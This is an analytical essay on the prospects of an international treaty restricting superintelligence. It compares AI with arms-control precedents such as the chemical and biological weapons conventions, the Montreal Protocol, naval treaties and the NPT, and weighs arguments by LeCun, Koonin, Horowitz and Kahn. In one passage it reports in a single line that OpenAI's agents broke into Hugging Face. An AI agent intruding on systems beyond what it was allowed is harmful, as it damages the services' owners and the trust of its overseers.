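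The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons program. The program employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

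Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly cite the United States, which gave up weapons that worked. But they can't cite the convention as a success without mentioning that the Soviet Union violated it on a vast scale for nearly two decades. Opponents can cite the Soviet program as evidence that a ban without inspections didn't stop a government determined to cheat, but it doesn't show whether a ban with inspections would have.

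The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, required members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors watched. The United States and Russia owned most of the world's chemical weapons at the time. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles, which had totaled more than 70,000 tonnes across all members.

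A declared stockpile may not be everything a state has. Syria joined the convention in 2013, handed over about 1,300 tonnes, and, according to international investigators, went on to use sarin and chlorine against its own people. Britain holds Russia responsible for the nerve-agent poisoning of a former spy in Salisbury in 2018, a year after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. Even with these failures, the convention is the strongest counterexample on this list to the idea that states won't give up a weapon they already have.

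### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays, and companies made large profits from them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to cutting production in steps. It restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and governments later added a fund to help poorer members switch. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

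Governments report their own production under the Montreal Protocol, and scientists can measure the gases in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell. Countries have now phased out about 99 percent of the substances covered by the protocol.

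The phase-out of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol is the clearest success, and it shows that states can regulate a valuable commercial technology worldwide. But no government feared that giving up aerosol propellants would leave it vulnerable to a rival, and manufacturers could sell substitutes. The case refutes the claim that profitable technologies are unstoppable, though it is much weaker evidence about military competition.

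### Genetic research

Scientists themselves organized the restraint in the next two cases. By the early 1970s they could join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA, and some of them feared that they might create a dangerous microbe by accident. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules for the laboratories it funded.

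Researchers seem to have kept to the pause, although it relied on trust. In 1977 *Science* reported that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the later rules by using a piece of carrier DNA before officials certified it. Officials relaxed the rules over the next few years as experience suggested the danger was smaller than scientists had feared.

The Asilomar pause is only a modest counterexample to the claim that competitive scientists will never stop, because it lasted only about seven months and the people who kept it were a small community who mostly knew one another and relied on public grants. It also weakens the objection that any pause in AI would become permanent, since the paused field later produced a major industry.

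Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. It might prevent some genetic diseases, and a government or clinic might also want to use it for enhancement. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Many countries went further and outlawed it. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos, a few of them with exceptions.

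In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to resist HIV and that twin girls had been born. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, by which time a third child had been born. Nobody else had publicly claimed such a birth by the mid-2020s, so national laws and professional pressure seem to have kept a desirable technology rare. They did not prevent it entirely, because one small team could do it with ordinary laboratory equipment. A similar record for AI would satisfy someone who wants fewer AI-enabled crimes, but not someone who thinks a single superintelligence could end humanity.

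### Bans on weapons that hardly existed

Some people propose banning superintelligence before anyone can build it. Governments have tried early bans before, with mixed results. At the Hague in 1899 they adopted three declarations, the first of which prohibited dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods for five years. They renewed it in 1907, but Germany and France were among the powers that did not join. By 1911 Italian airmen were throwing bombs from aeroplanes in Libya, and in the First World War both sides bombed cities.

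The second declaration banned projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The American delegate, Alfred Mahan, refused to support it, partly because nobody had shown that such shells would be crueler than other weapons. Germany accepted it, but in April 1915 German troops released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which the wording arguably didn't cover. Both sides were soon firing gas shells, and gas killed around 90,000 soldiers in the war. No inspectors enforced the declarations, which also ceased to apply if a state that hadn't accepted them joined a war.

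Countries followed the third declaration, against bullets that expand in the body, more closely. Britain at first refused to give up these bullets but joined the declaration in 1907, and armies have mostly kept to the rule since. Expanding bullets gave an army little that ordinary ones did not, whereas bombers and gas seemed to offer a way to win.

The ban on blinding lasers fits this pattern. By the early 1990s the United States was developing portable lasers that could damage eyesight at long range, and China was offering one to foreign buyers. In 1995 governments adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't require inspections, and it still allows lasers for aiming, measuring distance and temporary dazzling. The Pentagon cancelled its leading project that October, China later stopped making its version, and both countries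 joined the protocol. No army is known to have used such weapons on a significant scale.

Countries can therefore agree to ban a technology early, even when they have working prototypes, but only if it does not look decisive. Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers. Companies and governments describe superintelligence as the most decisive technology possible, which makes it much more like the bomber than like blinding lasers.

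### Fourteen years without a battleship race

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets of huge battleships. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to scrap dozens of ships they had finished or begun. The treaty limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in a ratio of 5 for the United States, 5 for Britain, 3 for Japan, and about 1.7 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons.

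The treaty had no inspectors. Nobody could hide a battleship, but a government could understate its size, and some did. The navies also began competing in heavy cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. A further treaty in 1930 capped the cruisers of the three largest navies. Many Japanese officers had always resented Japan's lower ratio, and in December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave. The limits expired at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had permitted.

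For about 14 years, the treaty held back the most expensive weapons of the age, in countries that had the money and shipyards to build them. Historians often call it a failure because the Pacific war followed, but whether 14 years counts as success depends on the goal. An AI treaty that lasted that long would succeed if governments wanted time for research on controlling advanced AI, but not if they needed to prevent superintelligence forever. As happened with the cruisers, a cap on the size of training runs might also lead developers to put their money into methods that it doesn't count.

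### From these cases to AI

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known version of the argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that many people who feared advanced AI had barely considered slowing it down because they assumed nobody could. Much of her evidence concerns ordinary caution without a treaty. For instance, scientists have largely avoided human cloning, and American regulators blocked trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacterium kills several hundred thousand people a year.

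AI Impacts followed this up with case studies by Jeffrey Heninger of nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine faster. In each case, people with a strong incentive to go ahead held back or met regulations and public opposition. The studies are good evidence against the idea that any technology with enough economic value is unstoppable, but weaker evidence about a race between great powers, because a country that rejects challenge trials doesn't expect a rival to gain control over it as a result.

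Ferguson's comparison of nuclear power with nuclear weapons makes the nuclear-power case less encouraging. The world has 436 working reactors and roughly 28 times as many warheads. By his figures, nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from 15.5 percent in 1996 to 8.6 percent in 2022, a decline he attributes partly to politicians overreacting to accidents. If he is right, societies restrained the useful application more than the dangerous one. AI rules could do the same if they burden medical software but leave military laboratories unrestricted.

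In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that people notice the technologies around them and overlook those that were considered and abandoned, so history looks more like an unbroken advance than it was. This bias is a good reason to distrust the impression that restraint is rare, but it doesn't show how often restraint happens. Counting abandoned projects wouldn't show that either, because many were simply too expensive or didn't work.

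Ferguson then proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance of advanced AI to set up a nonproliferation regime for models like Mythos, the American company Anthropic's system that is exceptionally good at finding security flaws. He also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore fears an American cyberattack.

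His own account of the Cold War makes this less certain. He writes that the superpowers limited their strategic arsenals only in the 1970s because the Soviets weren't ready to talk until they had caught up. If China reasons the same way, it has a motive to wait while it is behind. He also compares AI companies to the American mafia, which grew rich on drugs the government had prohibited. Drug prohibition is one of the best-known examples of a ban that a profitable industry survived, so it should count as a precedent as much as the nuclear treaties do.

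### "Like banning jet engines in 1920"

In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Yann LeCun replied that such a ban would be like banning jet engines in 1920. LeCun shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for work that made modern AI possible, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025 to start his own company.

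He has made this comparison for years. TechSpot quoted him in 2023 saying that worrying about human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. That October, he used the comparison to argue against regulation in general, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Chief AI Guy Says Don't Regulate Us* (2023). He argues that nobody can write sensible rules for a machine without knowing how it works. He doesn't claim that governments are unable to agree on a ban, so the history of arms control doesn't rebut his argument.

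He is right about the dates. A French engineer, Maxime Guillaume, patented a form of turbojet in 1921, and the first jet aircraft flew in Germany in 1939. His argument also exposes a weakness in some proposals. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a poor route to human-level AI. If so, a cap designed around training runs for language models could slow a useful technology without restraining the dangerous one.

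But in 1920 nobody was spending billions to build a jet, whereas LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, has raised $1.03 billion to develop a different AI design, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). He hopes its systems will plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence". He also allowed that better language models could be a slow path there. In 2023 he said that AI models couldn't really reason. In a June 2026 speech to a UN meeting, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he accepted that they could invent new things "a little bit" in coding and mathematics. He still expects human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years.

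Some of the dangers don't depend on human-level AI. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used for firewalls and other critical systems, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face. LeCun told the UN meeting that such risks are greatly overstated. He may be right, but his jet engine analogy doesn't support that claim, because the claim is about machines that already exist. Governments were able to regulate the aeroplanes they had without knowing how a jet would work. In 1919, a year before the date in his analogy, they signed a convention in Paris that required aircraft on international flights to have certificates of airworthiness and their pilots to have licences.

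LeCun also argues that engineers made aircraft safe by testing and improving them over decades. In an interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he mocked the idea that anyone would put a thousand people on an untested jet and send it across the Atlantic. The history of the Comet, the first jet airliner, supports him. After two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, Britain grounded the fleet, investigators found metal fatigue, and engineers redesigned the aircraft. Supporters of a ban reply that a superintelligence that escaped human control might leave no one to investigate. Whether they are right depends on how AI would fail, which the history of aviation can't settle.

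A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites the years before the first nuclear test as a precedent for acting early. When chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, nobody had a working design for a bomb. The first one exploded less than seven years later. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues in early 1939 to keep their results secret, but a team in Paris published anyway. Nobody can yet say whether superintelligence is as far off as the jet was in 1920 or as close as the bomb was in 1938. If governments prepare for the shorter wait and turn out to be wrong, they will have wasted some effort on negotiations and, if they also impose a ban, delayed useful research.

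That drawback concerns LeCun most. He told the UN meeting that limiting access to AI for security reasons was like limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. Governments did restrict printing; England, for example, required printers to obtain licences, with interruptions, until 1695, and few people now wish it had continued. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, another reply to Miotti, takes a middle position. It accepts that governments should test and approve powerful AI systems, as they have regulated nuclear energy and recombinant DNA. But it rejects his ban as unrealistic and likely to block tools that people may need against pandemics and other threats.

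## How often treaties work, and what caused the restraint

A government deciding whether to spend years on an AI agreement needs some idea of how often treaties succeed and whether they caused the restraint that followed them, not just examples of past restraint.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). It draws on a search of about 24,000 records for studies that measured a treaty's effects. The search found 224 studies, of which 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no significant effect in the intended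 direction.

A few results were the opposite of what one would expect. Countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards, while a trade treaty, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

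The studies measured different things, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which divides an estimated effect by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. If a treaty cuts a pollutant by 20 percent and the standard error is 5 points, Z is 4 and the treaty looks like a clear success. If the data are poor and the standard error is 20 points, Z is 1 and the same cut doesn't count as significant. "No significant effect" therefore includes both treaties that did nothing and treaties whose effects nobody could detect. Poirier and Hoffman accept this, and write that many of these treaties either haven't worked or haven't been studied rigorously enough.

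The finding's scope is often exaggerated. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on the environmental site Earth.Org, calls it an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist. The review covered 53 treaties, about 0.02 percent of that total, and only ones that researchers had chosen to study. It also left out agreements between only two countries, such as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, so it is weak evidence about a deal between the United States and China.

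Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature negotiators can choose that was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. The team's published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, had already listed enforcement as a comparison to make, so the team is less likely to have picked out this pattern afterwards. But governments may accept harsh penalties mainly when they expect to comply, which would make penalties look more effective than they are. They may also insist on inspections mainly when they expect cheating, which would make inspections look less useful than they are.

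Smaller groups of countries also did better. Mathieu Poirier, a co-author of the review, suggested to Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work?*) that this may be because their members already think alike. A later study of a different outcome, war between 1850 and 2014, is more favorable to treaties. Eslava, Esteves and Rohner (2025) used worldwide surges in treaty-making, which affect some pairs of countries more than others, to separate the effect of treaties from the effect of already friendly relations. They found that more treaties made war less likely between a strong country and a weak one, which does not describe the United States and China.

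### Countries that give up what they never wanted

States often sign treaties that require what they already planned to do. Congress ordered the US Army to destroy most of its old chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature, and Nixon gave up biological weapons three years before the Biological Weapons Convention. So those treaties did not cause the whole change.

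This selection effect can make a useless treaty look effective. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have no interest in nuclear weapons and never seek them. The other 20 are interested, and half of them will seek a bomb whether or not they sign a treaty. Suppose 76 of the uninterested countries sign, along with 4 of the interested ones. Among the 80 members, 2 seek a bomb, or 2.5 percent. Among the 20 non-members, 8 do, or 40 percent. Non-members are 16 times as likely to seek a bomb, although the treaty has changed nobody's behavior.

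Fuhrmann and Li's *Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment* provides direct evidence of this kind of sorting. It covers the 109 states that could join regional treaties banning nuclear weapons from their territory. States were less likely to ratify if they had been in military conflicts, which give a state reason to want a bomb, or had nuclear-related resources, which help it build one.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for it in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which tested the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have joined, given its circumstances, then paired members with similar non-members. In the imaginary example, this would pair interested members with interested non-members, and the false effect would vanish. In the real data, a large effect remained. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given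 year was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, about a sixth as high.

The method works only if researchers can observe what makes countries want the bomb, but governments hide this. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes this criticism but still calls the result the most credible statistical answer so far. A hidden factor would need a quite large effect to reverse it. Nuclear programs are also few and secret, so reclassifying a handful of them can change the findings. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, 6 found less proliferation among treaty members and 7 found mixed results or no significant relationship.

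A companion article, CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, notes that in 50 years only North Korea left the treaty and that no country has built a bomb while under its inspections. That record alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the restraint. A treaty whose members had never wanted the bomb would have an equally good record, as would an AI treaty among forty countries with no frontier developers.

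But a treaty that changes nothing when a government signs it may still matter later. The first CSIS article describes countries where new leaders with nuclear ambitions inherit a commitment they would never have made. Leaving would mean expelling inspectors, which would alert any country that might impose sanctions or attack.

### Why rivals rarely limit their arms

Most rivals never sign an arms control agreement. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. The rarity is puzzling because two rivals who both spend money on arms may end up with the same balance of power they started with.

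Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame monitoring. An agreement needs enough of it to catch cheats, but inspectors who look for banned weapons also learn other military secrets. In their model, one state could arm secretly while another watches. In each period, secret arming succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it doesn't succeed, the other state detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. Success also exposes the cheating, because the state will use its new weapons to bargain. Let $S$ be the benefit of the deal, which a cheat loses when exposed, $G$ the gain from being newly armed, and $k$ the cost of trying. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, a state can be trusted to comply when

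$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \lambda G - k.$$

Suppose $S$ is 50, $G$ is 150 and $k$ is 5, all invented values. If secret arming has a 20 percent chance of success, the other state needs at least a 38 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the chance of success is 30 percent, the required detection rate rises to 71 percent, so weapons that a state can build quickly need much closer monitoring.

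Sometimes spies and satellites are enough to detect cheating. Otherwise the state must let inspectors in, and it will refuse if the access they need would help its rival win a war or an arms race. Without that danger, a deal is always possible in the model, however tempting it is to cheat, because the state could give inspectors full access.

Coe and Vaynman checked this against history. Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships because spies could easily see them being built. The same governments failed to limit air forces because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had. In the Cold War, a 1964 American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed, but a similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had improved.

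The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, needed inspectors because mobile launchers could evade satellites. The United States first demanded access anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept such visits itself. Negotiators settled on inspections at one missile factory, with a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving the plant without revealing the design of other missiles.

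In Iraq, for example, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programs by 1996, but he kept inspectors out of his palaces and away from the office that ran his personal security. According to Coe and Vaynman, he feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as proof that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

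Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the cases matter, but it doesn't mean fear of inspections explains 40 percent of failures, because Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study. Several changes also coincided in the INF talks, including less intrusive inspections and new Soviet leaders. Vaynman argues in a later book that such political change encourages agreements, because a government that was sure its rival would cheat now has some reason to take a chance.

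The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, offers a blunter explanation. It argues that hostile states won't limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington overlooks violations to keep negotiations alive. Coe and Vaynman's argument implies, however, that a rival's intentions don't matter if there is enough monitoring. This is true only if someone acts on what the monitors find, which fits Hoffman and colleagues' finding that enforcement is associated with better results but transparency alone is not.

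### Low demand, cheap substitutes and pressure from stronger states

A restraint can last for decades with little help from the agreement. Three other causes come up repeatedly in the cases above.

Sometimes there was little demand for what a treaty restricted, as with expanding bullets and missile defense. The United States closed its only permitted missile-defense site in 1976, within months of completing it. In other cases there was a good substitute. Other chemicals could replace CFCs, and countries with hydrogen bombs had less need for anthrax weapons.

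A third explanation for restraint is pressure from a stronger state. The United States pushed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, to give up their nuclear programs. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 missile agreements as largely superpower projects, and quotes the scholar Hedley Bull's view that they preserved "the existing distribution of power". If these agreements worked because of pressure from stronger states, they are poor models for restraining the United States and China on AI, since no stronger state exists to pressure them.

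Timing can help separate an agreement's effect from these other causes. An agreement probably didn't make a state stop an activity if the state had stopped before it signed, but it was probably holding the state back if the activity started again as soon as the agreement ended. Japan began building the battleship *Yamato* in the first year after the naval limits expired. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and was installing new interceptors in Alaska by 2004. Neither example is conclusive, because governments tend to leave a treaty when they start to want what it forbids.

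### Thirteen cases on four conditions

The table shows whether each case described earlier meets four conditions. A "yes" for incentive means a leading government, industry or research community strongly wanted the technology, and a "yes" for ability means that party could have gone ahead when the restraint began. Restraint counts as lasting if the leading parties held back for at least ten years. For bans on use, only their conduct in war matters. The last column shows whether the agreement probably changed what a leading party did.

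| Case | Strong incentive | Ability | Restraint lasted | Agreement contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague ban on bombs from balloons (1899) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hague ban on gas shells (1899) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hague ban on expanding bullets (1899) | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
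| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pause on recombinant DNA (1974) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on blinding lasers (1995) | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on heritable genome editing (2015) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

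These ratings are judgments, and some could go the other way. The Chemical Weapons Convention is rated "yes" for lasting because the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles, but someone who gives more weight to the chemical attacks in Syria and Salisbury would write "partly". The DNA pause fails the ten-year test even though it did what its organisers wanted. The missile-defense treaty is rated "yes" for incentive because the Soviet Union and the United States both planned missile defenses in the 1960s, although American enthusiasm later faded.

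Lasting ten years is also a modest standard. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, another American Academy essay, lists the INF Treaty, which lasted three decades, among several abandoned arms agreements.

### How the comparison changes the success rate

A case counts as a clear success if it has a "yes" in both of the last two columns. Counting "partly" as "yes" gives a more generous total.

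| Comparison set | Cases | Clear successes | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 13 | 4 (31%) | 8 (62%) |
| Weapons only | 10 | 3 (30%) | 6 (60%) |
| Weapons based on technology with large civilian uses | 6 | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) |
| Weapons that a leading power strongly wanted and could build | 5 | 2 (40%) | 2 (40%) |
| Highly profitable civilian products | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) |

The third row covers aircraft, poison gas, germ weapons, the two nuclear cases and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It has the lowest rate, as Coe and Vaynman's argument would predict, because civilian uses make cheating easier to hide. But the row's boundary is blurry. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications to some degree, so an analyst who wanted a different rate could move a case or two into or out of the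 row.

The last row shows why narrow comparisons can mislead. The Montreal Protocol is the only case counted for profitable products, so adding drug prohibition as a failure would cut the success rate from 100% to 50%.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember treaties more than failed negotiations, which leave less of a record. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares the exit terms of eight agreements, five of which are in the table. The list suits that purpose, but it would overstate how often attempts at agreement succeed, because governments concluded all eight. As Maas pointed out, people also forget abandoned technologies, which biases the sample the other way.

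The success rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Among the five strongly wanted weapons, it is 40 percent. It falls to 25 percent if we add three failures from Coe and Vaynman: the interwar attempts to limit air forces and armies, and the 1964 missile freeze. Also adding the 1972 missile agreement and the INF Treaty as successes brings it back to 40 percent. Even if the original five were a random sample of such attempts, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 5 to 85 percent.

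In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacks a ready substitute. This finding weakens the case for a cap most. For such technologies, they think the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent is to stop others from acquiring them and agree on norms for their use. The table contains no obvious counterexample. The superpowers that gave up missile defenses could still deter an attack by threatening to retaliate, and navies that stopped building battleships could still build cruisers and aircraft carriers.

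Their claim is hard to refute, though, because almost any weapon that states kept can be called a substitute afterwards for the one they gave up. The claim that hostile states never limit "critical" capabilities has the same problem if people decide what was critical by looking at what states refused to limit. Testing these claims requires definitions of "substitute" and "critical" that don't depend on the outcome.

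A record with no successes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If governments had seriously tried five times to limit a technology of this kind and failed every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 percent, because five straight failures would then happen about one time in twenty ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$). Such a record is consistent with giving an AI treaty a 5 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance. Choosing between those estimates requires knowing how strongly governments will want the AI systems that a treaty forbids, what they could use instead, and how easily rivals could detect a violation.

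## Comparing AI with nuclear technology, feature by feature

People assessing how hard an AI treaty would be to enforce usually start by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Supporters of limits say that both are dangerous, strategically important and hard to build. Critics reply that AI software, unlike a bomb, can be sent by email. Each side can add more points, and *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) charts ten similarities and ten differences. Counting them doesn't show how hard a treaty would be to enforce, because many have no bearing on control. For example, one listed difference is that AI "can resemble human intelligence", which would matter little to an inspector.

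A better test starts from what made the first case work. An airport metal detector finds guns because guns contain metal. A kitchen knife has little else in common with a pistol, but the detector finds it too, while a plastic pistol gets through. To test whether nuclear controls could work for AI, someone has to:

1. say what the controls achieved, and by what mechanism;
2. find the features of nuclear technology that the mechanism relied on;
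3. check whether AI has those features, or others that would do the same job;
4. look for anything about AI that would defeat the mechanism anyway.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency keep accounts of enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb needs one or the other, each additional bomb needs more, and producing either material takes an industrial plant. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a weapon, so its inspectors know how much missing material would matter. The question for AI is whether inspectors could count anything equivalent.

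### Koonin's three problems

Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, has made the fullest recent case against the nuclear model for AI regulation. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he does not object to rules on how people use AI in hiring, medicine or policing, which governments already have, but he argues that regulating the work that produces more capable systems faces three problems.

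AI programs are hard to verify because, unlike nuclear programs, they leave no physical evidence. Satellites, seismic sensors and air samples can reveal enrichment plants and bomb tests, and governments can track and intercept nuclear materials. He writes that a data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that handles advertising or weather forecasts. Anyone can send a model's weights across the world in seconds, and researchers have published the main methods. He says a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account", and that an observer couldn't tell the training of a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers from a weather forecast.

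Koonin ranks nuclear weapons as the easiest to detect, biological weapons as harder and AI as the hardest. A biological weapons program needs only a good laboratory, but it may still leave traces. A company that makes DNA to order might recognise a dangerous sequence, large trials need people or animals, and a government that plans to release a disease may vaccinate its own population first. He sees no such clues for AI. He also says AI is making biological weapons harder to control, because it could help someone design a sequence that the screening databases don't contain.

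The self-interest problem is that states keep agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and break them when it requires more. Koonin points to climate agreements, where governments made commitments and then withdrew, revised their targets or let emissions rise. He expects AI to be harder, since a state that holds back could lose military power as well as income. He also argues that outsiders could see whether open democracies were complying, but compliance would be effectively optional for secretive authoritarian states, so a treaty would mostly restrain the countries that worry him least. In Hirschman's terms, this is a perversity argument.

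The third problem is that people want what AI offers. Few countries gave up much by forgoing nuclear weapons. He argues that limits on AI development would deprive countries of better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, and that doctors, farmers and programmers would press their governments to drop the limits. He considers whether public hostility to AI might keep the limits in place, but thinks most of it concerns how organisations use AI and how much energy it consumes.

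Only the verification problem clearly sets AI apart from nuclear technology. The superpowers also had strategic reasons to cheat on nuclear agreements, and they still limited their missiles. "Cheap", like "critical" in the last section, needs a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. On benefits, Koonin compares all of AI with nuclear weapons and leaves out nuclear power. Nuclear power was useful and had powerful backers, yet its share of the world's electricity still shrank, according to figures from his Hoover colleague Ferguson. A cap on new training runs would also let doctors keep the AI tools they already have, though they would miss out on whatever larger models might have added.

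Koonin says AI governance isn't impossible. He calls a comprehensive treaty futile but would support narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. His models are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the screening of DNA orders. Few people would lose anything by such bans, so they avoid his second and third problems, but not obviously the first. Someone who uses a copied model to help design a pathogen may need only a few chips, which would be very hard to detect. Screening DNA orders can still help because it checks the DNA, regardless of the software used to design it.

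### A general-purpose technology

Michael Horowitz directs Perry World House, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), their main objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the combustion engine. They name three differences between AI and nuclear technology.

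One difference is that AI has a wider range of uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the technology's most important geopolitical use has been in weapons. Most uses of AI are commercial, and even armed forces will use much of it for tasks such as supporting decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no excludable input, meaning one that its owners can keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest to being such an input, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. But smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Horowitz and Kahn also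 expect Chinese companies to catch up eventually, and call the present concentration temporary.

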